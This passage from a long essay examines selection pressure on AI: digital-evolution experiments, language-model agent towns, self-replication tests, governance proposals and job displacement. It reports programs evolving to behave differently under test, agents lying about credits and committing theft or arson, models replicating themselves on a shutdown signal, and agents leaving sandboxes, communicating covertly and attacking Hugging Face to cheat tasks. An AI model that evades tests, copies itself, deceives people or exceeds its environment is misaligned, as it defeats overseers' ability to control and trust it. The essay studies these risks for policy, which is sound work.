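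Avida, a later system, lets experimenters award extra processor time for chosen tasks. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They started 50 populations of 3,600 programs from an ancestor that could only copy itself. Programs ran faster if they performed any of nine logical operations, and harder operations increased their speed more. The hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit, multiplied a program's speed by 32. It evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50 populations where only this operation was rewarded, because programs gained no speed from the simpler operations that served as steps towards it.

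Programs in Avida also evolved to evade an experimenter's rule. Charles Ofria, one of its developers, wanted to study mutation without letting programs become faster copiers. He ran every new mutant alone in a test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The test always used the same input numbers, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers.

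Ofria switched to random inputs. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. He finally stopped copying speeds from rising by tracking them along each lineage in the main population. The story appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes.

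Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would need to be selfish already to have a motive for hiding its traits from breeders. Ofria's programs concealed their copying speed without having any motives. His test deleted fast copiers, so any mutation that slowed a program down only during the test helped it survive, and such mutations spread.

### Copying that nobody programmed

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote their first self-copying programs by hand. *Computational Life* (2024) found that such programs can also arise from random code that nobody selects for any goal. Several kinds of copier could coexist for a long time, so competition between them continued. Two 2026 studies built on this work, using machine code for the Z80, a simple 1970s processor.

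In July 2026, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues published *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, which examined whether copying and useful work could evolve together. They filled 32 separate grids with 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes. Each grid had its own task, calculating a particular polynomial. In every round, each program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes changed at random. The system then tested each program on three inputs. Programs that failed had a 30% chance of meeting a partner, and programs that passed had a much higher chance.

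When two programs met, the system joined their code, ran it for a limited number of steps and cut the result in half. The system had no built-in way to copy programs, so a program could spread only if its own code wrote its bytes over its partner's. Programs therefore competed for space as well as for chances to run.

Self-copying programs arose consistently and took over the grids. The first common type needed all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell as it spread. A later type used a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Copying then took only a few bytes, so the same program could also do arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose again.

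In control runs without the tasks, the compact copiers still took over, but more slowly. They had an advantage even there because they survived mutation better. When the researchers removed the block-copy instruction and its close relatives from the language, programs evolved a copying loop instead. With tasks, programs that used the loop consistently took over, but without tasks they had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

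In another control, the system copied programs automatically, and the populations solved more of the harder tasks. Programs that had to copy themselves had less room for useful work. This favours domesticated AI over feral AI where people want useful work, because a system that people copy does not have to use resources to spread itself.

Cicala and colleagues also penalized programs for running too long during the test. At the usual penalty, a program that passed after 50 steps had a 97% chance of meeting a partner, compared with 70% for one that used all 512 steps. Programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they also evolved to distinguish the test from a meeting by checking a storage location that held the test input, usually a number above zero, during the test but always held zero when a meeting began. These programs stopped early if the number was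 above zero and otherwise went on to copy themselves.

This did no harm, because the programs still gave correct answers. But it again shows that a program needs only a conditional instruction to behave differently under test, if the test differs detectably from ordinary use.

### When stealing destroys the energy for copying

In *Tapes Together Strong* (September 2026), Jha, Cicala and colleagues gave Z80 programs an instruction for stealing energy from a partner. The population was 16,384 random programs of 32 bytes each. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and could store up to 255. Every instruction used one unit, and the partner with more energy was more likely to execute the next instruction. A fifth of any stolen energy was lost in the transfer.

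Stealing gave a program an immediate advantage, whatever its partner did, but it stayed rare when programs were paired at random and had no memory of past partners. In a further test without mutation, Jha and colleagues added working copiers and stealing programs to random code, with each type making up 1% of the population. The stealing programs stayed below 20%.

The explanation Jha and colleagues offer is that stealing can destroy the energy needed for copying. Let each program receive $\epsilon$ units and need $L$ writes to copy itself. With every write, a stealing program also takes $\delta$ units from its partner and keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of them. Each write then removes $1+(1-\alpha)\delta$ units from the pair's total, and the energy runs out before the copy is complete if

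$$2\epsilon < L\,\big(1+(1-\alpha)\,\delta\big).$$

The shortest hand-written copier needed 11 bytes. With $L=11$, $\epsilon=24$ and $\alpha=0.8$, stealing becomes self-defeating when $\delta$ exceeds about 17. This fits the results of the test without mutation, where programs that stole did significantly worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

However, the formula lets a program keep draining a partner that has nothing left. A partner with 24 units can lose only those 24, and a fifth of them, or 4.8, disappears. The pair still has about 43 units, easily enough for an 11-step copy. Two stealing programs can waste far more, because another fifth is lost each time one takes the energy back from the other. Stealing may therefore benefit a program while it is rare but become very harmful as it spreads, which would explain why the stealing programs neither took over nor died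 out.

When Jha and colleagues varied the efficiency of stealing, stealing programs averaged 21% of the population at 25% efficiency and 20% at 95%. If wasted energy were what limited stealing, more efficient stealing should have spread further. The researchers conclude that waste alone does not keep stealing rare, and that how programs evolve to copy themselves also matters.

They explored this with a simpler model, in which the richer of two individuals usually replaces the other with a copy of itself. Two cooperators each gain 2 units of wealth, and two defectors each lose 0.5. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. If the individuals interact first and their new wealth then determines which one reproduces, defectors take over, even though they make the population poorer. If wealth from earlier rounds determines it, cooperators take over,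 because they have saved more.

The restraint should therefore fail when stealing wastes little, when energy is so plentiful that waste does not matter, or when a program can use what it has stolen to reproduce before the losses affect it. It did fail in one of the Z80 experiments, in which programs with more than 128 units stopped receiving free energy and the richer program always ran first. When each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population. Jha and colleagues also tried taking the energy for each operation from the program whose memory it used, rather than from the program that ran it. Under this rule, an instruction for giving energy away became common instead.

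The results also depended on which programs met each other. When some places supplied much more energy than others, populations whose programs were paired at random remained simple and low in energy. Populations whose programs met only their neighbours built up energy and more complex code, because successful copiers could settle in energy-rich areas and spread outwards.

Jha and colleagues also made programs earn energy by doing sums. A program earned more by working alone than by working jointly, whatever its partner did, but two programs working jointly earned more than two working alone. Programs still evolved towards joint work, especially when they met only neighbours. They also solved more problems when free energy was scarce, so scarcity can favour useful work as well as theft.

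"Cooperation" has a narrow meaning in these experiments, because programs that did not steal still reproduced by erasing their partners. In the formal model, a program's new copy also inherits any energy left in the partner it overwrites, so a program that did not take this energy was often leaving it to its own offspring.

### Language-model agents in simulated towns

Unlike 32-byte programs, language-model agents can plan, talk and make agreements. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI put such agents into five simulated towns for 15 days (*Emergence World*, 2026). Each town had ten agents with the same ten roles. In each of four towns, all the agents used the same model, and the fifth town had a mixture of models.

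Each agent began with three computing credits. Its energy fell constantly, and it had to spend credits to recharge. An agent died if its energy reached zero or if the others voted to remove it. Agents could earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on grants. They could also steal credits, punch each other or burn down buildings, although the rules prohibited all three. The table combines the survival figures with crime totals from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account.

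| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 |

Akkil and colleagues count only 237 crimes in the mixed town. The figures come from one representative run per town, but repeated runs showed a similar overall pattern.

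Crime and survival had no simple relation. All ten agents survived in both the town with no crimes and the town with the most. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful but did not do what they needed to stay alive.

Most of the crime was also not an obvious response to scarcity. Of the 237 crimes that Akkil and colleagues count in the mixed town, 158 were punches, 55 were arson and only 24 were thefts. The agents were told that physical violence was criminal, but their instructions also listed punching as a way to restore "influence", one of the needs they had to maintain. The role of intelligence specialist included the advice to "take what you can". Some of the crime may therefore reflect the instructions.

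Scarcity did produce deception, which a count of crimes alone would not include. In the Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent asked others for credits and said it had none, although records showed it had some. They confirmed seven such cases in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town.

The other agents in a town also seemed to affect how an agent behaved. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town, but 0.4% in the mixed one. The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but three in the mixed one. Two Gemini agents committed 91% of the crimes there. Crime in the mixed town levelled off after a steep rise, which Akkil and colleagues suggest might reflect growing restraint. But according to the company's account, it levelled off when seven agents died, and the deaths alone could explain the change.

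The towns showed competition, but not evolution by natural selection. Agents died at different rates, but no survivor left successors that inherited its traits. Residents could vote to create new agents, and the mixed town approved one, but it never appeared. Deaths could change a town's mix of agents once, but traits could not build up over generations without reproduction and heredity.

### Language-model agents that reproduce

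In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated landscape gathered energy that they could use to reproduce. They reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. But resources were abundant, few agents died, and the researchers had disabled attacking and sharing, so the experiment does not show which kinds of agents would win if resources were scarce.

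Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that did include inheritance. Agents played a game in which they could give resources to one another. The more successful half survived each generation and passed advice to the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those that used GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the experiment had no control without selection, so the changes might have come from the way models rewrite advice.

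Pilgrim and colleagues included such a control in their simulated markets, where a fine for wrong answers made agents more accurate and a charge for text made them less accurate. The payment rules may also explain why selection was harsher in the second market. An agent's earnings covered its fines if it was right 80% of the time, and covered the charge for text if it used no more than 100 tokens per answer.

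At first, the average agent in either market lost more than 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. By the end, better agents had made the first market easier to survive in, and its average agent gained about 70 units a round. The second market never became that easy to survive in. Its average agent still used 160 tokens and lost 60 units a round, and the market depended on the new money that each replacement agent brought. About two of its twenty agents went bankrupt each round, compared with fewer than one in the first market. This faster turnover probably helped single lineages take over the second market.

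In those markets, a separate program decided when agents died and wrote the prompts of their replacements. Hintze came closer to self-reproduction, using language models small enough that a new one could be trained in every generation. Each model writes a program that serves as its genome. Running the program trains a new model to write the same program. Errors in the program are mutations, and later models inherit those that still allow reproduction.

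In one experiment, 100 such models each received the same computing budget per generation. They used part of it for their own training and the rest for offspring, so models that needed less computing to train could have more offspring. The first model made exact copies of its genome 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations the average was 92%, because two mutations that improved copying had spread through the whole population.

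In an earlier version, Hintze chose parents according to how little computation their training took. A mutant that barely trained its model supplied 99 of the 100 parents in generation 17. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Hintze had selected for speed instead of for successors that could reproduce, much as Pilgrim and colleagues' second market rewarded short answers instead of correct ones.

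Hintze also followed single lineages to see what happened to traits that were not selected for. Models in one lineage could at first recall 100 facts when asked, but this did not affect their reproduction. After 300 steps, they answered only 84 of the questions correctly. Another lineage carried a short story, which lost its title and many of its words. In a third, Hintze selected only for skill at a simple catching game. The models learned to play it perfectly in 107 steps, but their copying code deteriorated. One mutation, found in about two thirds of them, doubled the computation needed to make a copy.

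Behaviour that benefits humans could disappear from AI systems even if it did not slow a lineage down, because small errors would accumulate unless somebody selected for the behaviour or restored it. Large commercial models are less exposed to this risk than Hintze's, since developers can copy their weights exactly. The risk is greater when a model trains its successor, or when a developer retrains a model for one purpose and tests nothing else.

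### From tiny programs to capable agents

Parasitism and theft spread in these experiments when a program could use what others had without ruining its own chances of reproducing. Tierra's parasites used other programs' copying code, which still worked for its owners afterwards. Among the Z80 programs, stealing remained rare when it damaged a supply that the stealing lineage also needed. Local interaction helped keep stealing rare because programs then often met their own relatives.

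Capable AI systems might often be closer to the first case. A server seized by an AI system would probably run about as well as before, so theft would waste much less than the fifth lost in Jha and colleagues' experiment. The new copies could also start work at once, before any wider damage affected them. So although waste may have restrained the Z80 programs, it is a weak reason to expect restraint from feral AI.

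Even when programs evolved to cooperate, the benefits went to other programs. None of the experiments included anyone in the position of unenhanced humans, who reproduce slowly and whose resources AI systems could use. Sparing a partner's energy could benefit a Z80 program because its own copies might soon have that energy. AI systems would gain nothing comparable by leaving electricity to a town, though they might still do so if they needed the town's help. These experiments did not test that possibility.

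Experiments with tiny programs are good evidence that selection can produce parasites, and programs that behave differently when tested, without intelligence or intention, but they don't establish how likely this is among capable agents. A 32-byte program cannot foresee that theft will ruin it, make a binding agreement or follow an owner's instructions. An advanced AI system might do all of these, or might use the same abilities to steal more carefully. How language-model agents behave also depends heavily on their training, as the differences between the towns suggest.

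A more informative experiment would have capable agents that use up resources to reproduce, pass on their traits, and choose between helping people and keeping resources for themselves. It would also need simulated owners who could stop paying for agents that served them badly. In all these experiments, from Tierra to the simulated towns, the researchers could end the run at any time.

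## Who controls the copying of AI systems, and can that control last?

Outside the laboratory, people can still stop most AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they own or rent. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they never get a copy of the weights. The company therefore decides how many copies run, which versions to build on and when to retire a version. OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o, restore it and withdraw it again because nobody else had the weights.

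Other people influence these decisions. Customers move their spending from one model to another, cloud companies choose who can rent their machines, chip factories limit how many machines exist, and governments can forbid a release. Nobody plans the overall result, but people make each choice, which is why Boudry and Friederich regard today's AI as domesticated.

A program built on a private model can't escape this control just by copying itself. The copy still sends every question to the company's servers, so the company can disable the original and the copy together. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested models with published weights, which could run entirely on the researchers' own machines.

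Developers who publish a model's weights give up most of their control over its copying. Anyone with suitable hardware can run, copy or fine-tune the model, and the developer can't recall it. People still choose which published models to download and build on, so selective breeding continues, but no single decision can end a lineage.

Real AI development is also moving towards Harris's model, in which AI systems design their own successors and people control only the computing power. OpenAI gives its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that they completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's staff still set the tasks and decide what to train. But the less of a system they design themselves, the more their control depends on how well they can test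 it.

People could also keep formal control while losing the ability to use it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which competition or trust leads people to hand over decisions until the decisions become too complex to oversee. For example, a manager might approve every release an AI system recommended without being able to judge any of them. The review leaves this possibility aside and, like most tests of self-copying, concentrates on systems that actively evade control.

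### What tests of self-copying have found

Pan and colleagues gave two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, access to a computer's command line and told them to replicate themselves on that machine. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end without human help. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. Neither model refused. In one failed trial, the system ended its own run by shutting down the server that ran its model.

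The researchers also tested a chain of copies by telling the system to copy itself and instruct the copy to do the same. In another test, a shutdown signal triggered an instruction to replicate before shutting down. Both worked in at least some trials. But people had supplied the instructions, the files and a machine with enough room for two copies. The systems did not have to break into anything, pay for hardware or hide.

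The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined those harder steps separately in RepliBench (2025), a set of tests for skills such as obtaining computing power, copying weights out of a developer's servers and keeping a copy running. Models at the time managed many of the simpler tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", because Pan and colleagues' results support the existence of this capability and RepliBench's results count against it. Neither study demonstrated sustained replication under realistic conditions. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

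Performance has improved quickly since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. According to the technology publication Hyperight, two leading models succeeded in 60% of the institute's simplified self-replication tests.

These results show whether AI systems can copy themselves, not whether they are inclined to. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Müller and colleagues, citing a later study by Pan's group, say that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting. The two sources may differ on what counts as spontaneous. A system that copies itself as a step towards another assigned goal was not told to copy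 itself, but it might never have done so without that goal.

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with nine billion parameters, small by current standards, got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried. Models of up to thirty billion parameters could carry out many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

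Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Real devices have defences that the tests left out, but the test results weaken the assumption that whoever controls the data centres controls all AI copying.

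A fully realistic test would be dangerous because it would mean releasing a system that might escape. Uuk and colleagues therefore suspect that responsible research can't provide strong evidence on this question. If so, regulators who wait for conclusive evidence might not get it until an accident happens.

### When copies become an evolving population

An AI system that copies itself once may still fail to establish a population. If each system makes only one attempt to copy itself, a lineage with a 90% success rate has a 35% chance of lasting ten more generations, and one with a 50% success rate has a chance of about one in a thousand. If each system makes two attempts, a 90% success rate produces an average of 1.8 successors per system, and the lineage will probably grow. A 50% success rate produces an average of exactly one, and the lineage eventually dies out by chance.

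Growth also depends on how long copies survive. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in number within days. If it doubled every three days, it would grow by about 26% a day, and a single copy could become a million in two months. To shrink the population, defenders would have to remove more than about 21% of the copies every day. A company can do this in its own data centre by switching off the machines, but there is no common switch for devices in millions of homes, and their owners might not notice the extra program.

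A population that sustains itself still needs heritable variation before selection can change it. Copies of a model with identical weights might still carry different notes, instructions or tools, as the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets did. A replicator that could figure out unfamiliar devices could also pass on the methods it found. Unlike ordinary computer worms, which mostly lack this ability, an AI worm could start to evolve soon after it began to spread, though no study has yet observed this.

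Developers have already lost control of agents in other ways. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes three incidents in which agents left the environments their operators had set up for them. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old website and used it to exchange messages. In another, an agent being tested at AISI deceived real people. In the largest, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks.

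None of this was natural selection, because OpenAI's own software had started the agents and they were not trying to leave successors. But the incidents weaken the argument that AI systems stay under control because they run on a company's machines. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful, which resembles the self-sacrifice Shulman expected of copies that share values. Regulators also can't respond to failures that companies keep secret, and Moody says OpenAI seems to have known about the website incident for months before the public did.

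### Bostrom's two options

Even if developers prevented every escape, competition might lead them to breed systems that nobody wanted. Bostrom considers two ways to prevent this. One is to stop unwanted variants from arising, which he treats as only a supporting measure. The other is to change the conditions of competition so that the variants people value are the ones that spread.

Bostrom rejects the description of such a policy as help for the weak, because a society's laws and institutions already partly determine which types are fit. The policy would have to restrain only the systems that threatened to reduce the resources available to beings whose lives have value. It would not have to favour valued types everywhere. Robots without feelings, for example, could own property and do useful work, and people might gain from their presence.

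Outright bans would be a crude way to control which minds survive. In the scenario where uploads outsource their mental functions until nobody is conscious, banning outsourcing would also prevent its most productive uses. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise the minds people want to preserve, so that outsourcing would continue where it brought the greatest returns.

A small tax can be enough to keep faster-growing AI systems from crowding out slower ones. Suppose two types of system each hold half of a country's computing power, and without a tax one would grow by 5% per generation while the other would not grow. If the government takes about 2.4% of the faster type's computing power each generation and gives it to the slower type, both grow by 2.5% and keep their equal shares.

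It might seem unnecessary for a government to do this, since people who value a way of life can spend their own money on it. Bostrom gives three reasons why this might fail:

- **Theft.** More productive competitors might seize other people's property, or persuade governments to change the law in their favour. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not cover resources that nobody owns yet.
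- **Changing values.** Some of the valued population, or their descendants, may come to prefer rapid growth. Unless equally many change in the other direction, the valued type declines.
- **Free riding.** A million people might all want conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future. Each of them can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else.

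### Why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton would do

A single country could adopt such taxes, but Bostrom argues that selection would then act between countries. The country in the example grows by 2.5% per generation, while a rival with only the faster type would grow by 5%. If the two began with equal computing power, the rival would hold 90% of the total after about 91 generations, or less than two years at one generation a week. Governments that foresaw this might drop the policy long before they fell behind.

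Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. Because it would have no outside competitors, it could safely adopt policies that reduced growth. A singleton could be a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement. It could leave most of life alone and intervene only when some development threatened its basic laws.

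He considers whether valued beings might survive an open conflict instead. Alliances would probably include both those who cared only about growth and those who did not. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to their allies, so some valued beings could end up safe inside the winning coalition. But that coalition would itself be a kind of singleton, formed through a destructive war.

The numerical example supports the logic of Bostrom's argument, but the outcome depends on how much the policy slows growth. The policy in the example slowed growth a lot because it reserved half of the country's computing power for systems that did not grow. If the country reserved only 5%, its growth would fall from 5% to 4.75%, and the rival would need about 920 generations, or nearly eighteen years, to reach 90%. If the protected systems also prevented damaging accidents, the country might not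 fall behind at all. A local policy can therefore last a long time if it slows growth only slightly, though perhaps not indefinitely.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi arrives at a broader list of remedies. An "evolutionary future", in Assadi's sense, is one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Competition between companies or politicians does not count if people have deliberately set it up for a purpose. Any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

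1. A world government could ban practices that bring a military or economic advantage but that people don't want.
2. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate states agree not to use such practices, and keep to the agreement.
3. A strong defensive advantage could let a community ignore its competitors, because they could not take what it had.

Assadi uses the list to estimate a minimum risk. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions are absent, the risk is at least the chance that all three are absent. For example, suppose someone gives world government a 30% chance, strong coordination a 30% chance if there is no world government, and a strong defensive advantage a 30% chance if there is neither. The chance that all three are absent is then 0.7³, or about 34%. For that chance to fall below 5% with equal odds at each step, each condition would need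 odds above 63%. Assadi does not defend any particular figures, but argues that nobody can dismiss the risk without being quite confident about at least one of the conditions.

The actual risk could be higher than the minimum, because each condition only makes it possible to resist competition. A world government, for example, might choose not to act. The risk could also be lower if competition is less decisive than the calculation assumes.

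Assadi's second condition is close to Bostrom's position, since Bostrom would call an alliance a singleton if it could reliably enforce its agreements. The third condition is a real alternative to a singleton, because many independent communities could protect their own ways of life without a common authority. But a defensive advantage would not secure unclaimed resources, so a community could be safe from attack while its share of the world's computing power shrank.

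Advanced AI could strengthen control as well as competition. Assadi suggests that AI systems might enforce rules and preserve a civilization's values. They wouldn't have to age, they could keep detailed records of what people wanted, and if a system's goals began to drift, its operators could restore an earlier version. Assadi would count the result as humanity choosing its future even if only some people had decided which goals to give the systems, though those left out of the decision might disagree.

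Competition can change what people and AI systems value, so it also matters when humanity gains the power to stop competing. If that happened only after a long period of selection, those who used the power might no longer want what people want today.

### Proposals to control reproduction

Some proposals apply directly to AI reproduction and would not require a world government. In an early one, *Robot Evolution* (2021) suggested that robots that evolve physically should reproduce only in a few central facilities. Staff could limit the number of robots built each day, test each one before releasing it, and use a "kill switch" to stop production altogether.

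Müller and colleagues want similar control over software and support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In their reply to Boudry, they compare the present with the time before COVID-19. They say scientists already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter rules could have restricted those routes. The comparison supports early action on known dangers, but governments would still have to know which AI systems to regulate. To help with this, Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment". It would examine both the model and the whole system of agents around it for the conditions that allow evolution.

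Robots are easier to control centrally than software. A robot can't reproduce without a factory, whereas a small AI model might need only a device that somebody has already bought. Control through data centres would still work for models too large to run anywhere else, which are likely to be the most capable. It would be much less effective against small models whose weights are already public.

Harris's proposal to allot computing power by objective tests addresses how people choose among AI systems they control. Systems might still game such tests, but a flawed automatic score would not specifically reward deceiving people.

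This protection is weaker if only some of the computing power depends on such tests. In the earlier example, capable deceivers grew by a factor of 1.15 per generation and equally capable honest systems by 1.10. Starting from equal numbers, the deceivers would make up 90% of the two groups' total in about 49 generations. If objective tests decided nine tenths of the allocation and human impressions the rest, the deceivers' factor would fall to 1.105. Reaching 90% would then take about 484 generations, so the tests would delay the change but not prevent it. Many kinds of work, such as advice and teaching, have no objective test that covers everything people want from them.

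The two approaches therefore deal with different failures. Müller and colleagues' controls would stop systems from spreading without permission but would not prevent a licensed developer from choosing deceptive systems by mistake. Harris's tests might reduce such mistakes, but only where people still decide which systems run. A government could adopt both approaches, but a company that followed them voluntarily might lose business to one that released systems sooner and judged them by sales.

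### The 2026 proposals to pace development

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would help meet Assadi's second condition. A state will be reluctant to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same, so reliable ways to check would make an agreement easier to reach and keep.

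Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. Amodei proposed more specific legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

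The waiting period would have only a modest effect on selection between successive models. A 90-day wait would lengthen the shortest AI generation in Lo and Zhao's range from three months to about six, and the longest from a year to about 15 months. If a trait with a 5% advantage per generation started in 1% of the population and a generation took three months, the trait would reach 2.6% of the population after five years without the wait and 1.6% with it. The wait would not slow competition between systems already in use, such as agents that gain customers or copy one another's instructions.

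Its main benefit would be time to examine a new model before that model influenced its successors. This matters more as AI systems take over design work, because a hidden fault could otherwise pass into the next model before anyone found it. Outside evaluators would also make it harder for a company to keep incidents secret, and the power to block training would let the government directly influence which models have successors. These measures would need to last because, in Lo and Zhao's model, selection gradually reduces helpfulness once controls end. A temporary pause would therefore do little unless people used it to establish more permanent controls.

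David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established developers can pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a new competitor can, so they might gain from strict rules even if they sincerely believed in the danger. Rival chief executives might support the plan because they share a fear that none of them can act on alone, or because they share an interest in keeping new competitors out.

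Sacks's objection is strongest against requirements that would burden small companies whose models pose little risk. It is weaker against a rule that restricts only the largest developers, since slowing them might help others catch up. But if the rule applied in only one country, developers elsewhere would face no delay and could gain the advantage, which is the problem Bostrom describes.

### The dangers of concentrated power

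Bostrom himself warns that trying to create a singleton could produce a permanent, global, oppressive regime. He says whether to promote one now is a separate question from whether it could control evolution. Assadi also notes that efforts to prevent competition from eroding human values might fail or create other serious risks.

AI copying makes this danger worse. Past rulers depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to obey, but a ruler who controlled enough computing power could replace them with copies of a single loyal system. The technology that Assadi hopes could preserve humanity's chosen goals would preserve a dictator's goals just as well. Even without a dictator, a single authority controlling all AI reproduction might make a mistake that nobody else could notice or correct.

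Competition can cause harm without anyone intending it, and there may be no one able to stop it. If the traits people value are only a slight disadvantage, selection will remove them slowly, and accepting a permanent world regime to prevent such a slow change would be reckless. But if the disadvantage is large, or if uncontrolled replicators are about to spread, delay could make control impossible.

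Measures that keep later choices open are easier to justify under this uncertainty than a final settlement. Inspections of the largest data centres, agreed limits on how quickly AI systems design their successors, and a ban on releasing self-replicating agents would restrain competition without giving one authority control over everything else. Voters or courts could reverse them if they proved harmful. Bostrom's definition would cover an alliance that enforced only a few such rules, so there are options between unrestricted competition and a world government.

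How much power a central authority needs will depend partly on the size of the machines that dangerous systems require. Inspectors could plausibly visit every data centre capable of training a leading model, but monitoring every television box would require surveillance that reached into people's homes. Improving the security of such devices would counter small replicators with far less central power. It would also strengthen the defensive advantage that Assadi thinks could make a common authority unnecessary.

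## Could unenhanced humans keep their place?

Ordinary competition could displace people even if no AI system ever escaped or attacked anyone. People who cannot match AI at work might still live well on what they own, but only as long as they have the power to keep it. Whether unenhanced humans could keep their place is therefore a separate question for work, income and power.

### Matching AI at work

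Hendrycks expects AI systems to outperform people at essentially every task eventually. Microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons, so he estimates that an AI could do eleven days' worth of thinking in each second of a negotiation. It could read every book on a subject in hours and forget almost nothing. A person can maintain between 100 and 200 meaningful relationships, whereas AI systems might maintain millions and form groups too complex for people to join. A copied AI worker, like a copied upload, also doesn't have to grow up before it can work.

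Events since Hendrycks wrote this in 2023 have supported some of his claims better than others. The comparison with neurons exaggerates the speed of present systems, because a language model performs billions of operations for each word it produces. It may write a hundred times as fast as a person, but not a million times.

Copying has turned out to matter more. The 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours put in a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one person working full time about 440 years.

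AI performance also varies by task. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research, its agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. A job consists of many tasks, and AI may master some of them years before others. Jobs may therefore not follow the pattern of Go, Hendrycks's example, in which programs overtook people soon after catching up with them.

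AI labour can still be expensive. According to the same report, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, enough to pay several ordinary salaries. But the cost of finished work can fall quickly even if prices stay the same. The agents' success rate doubled between March and October, so an employer who paid for every attempt would have paid half as much for each success.

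People might keep a place in mixed teams because they make different mistakes than AI systems do. Hendrycks accepts that this could help at first, but he compares later teams to a jury of adults and toddlers. A weak member improves a group's decisions only if the others know when to listen to that member.

Some customers may also prefer a human. The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that this would protect much work. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks who would insist on a human one. His argument is reasonable for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but weaker for sport and theatre. People still watch human chess champions although programs play better. But performers can earn a living this way only if their human audience has money from other sources.

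### Why trade does not guarantee a living wage

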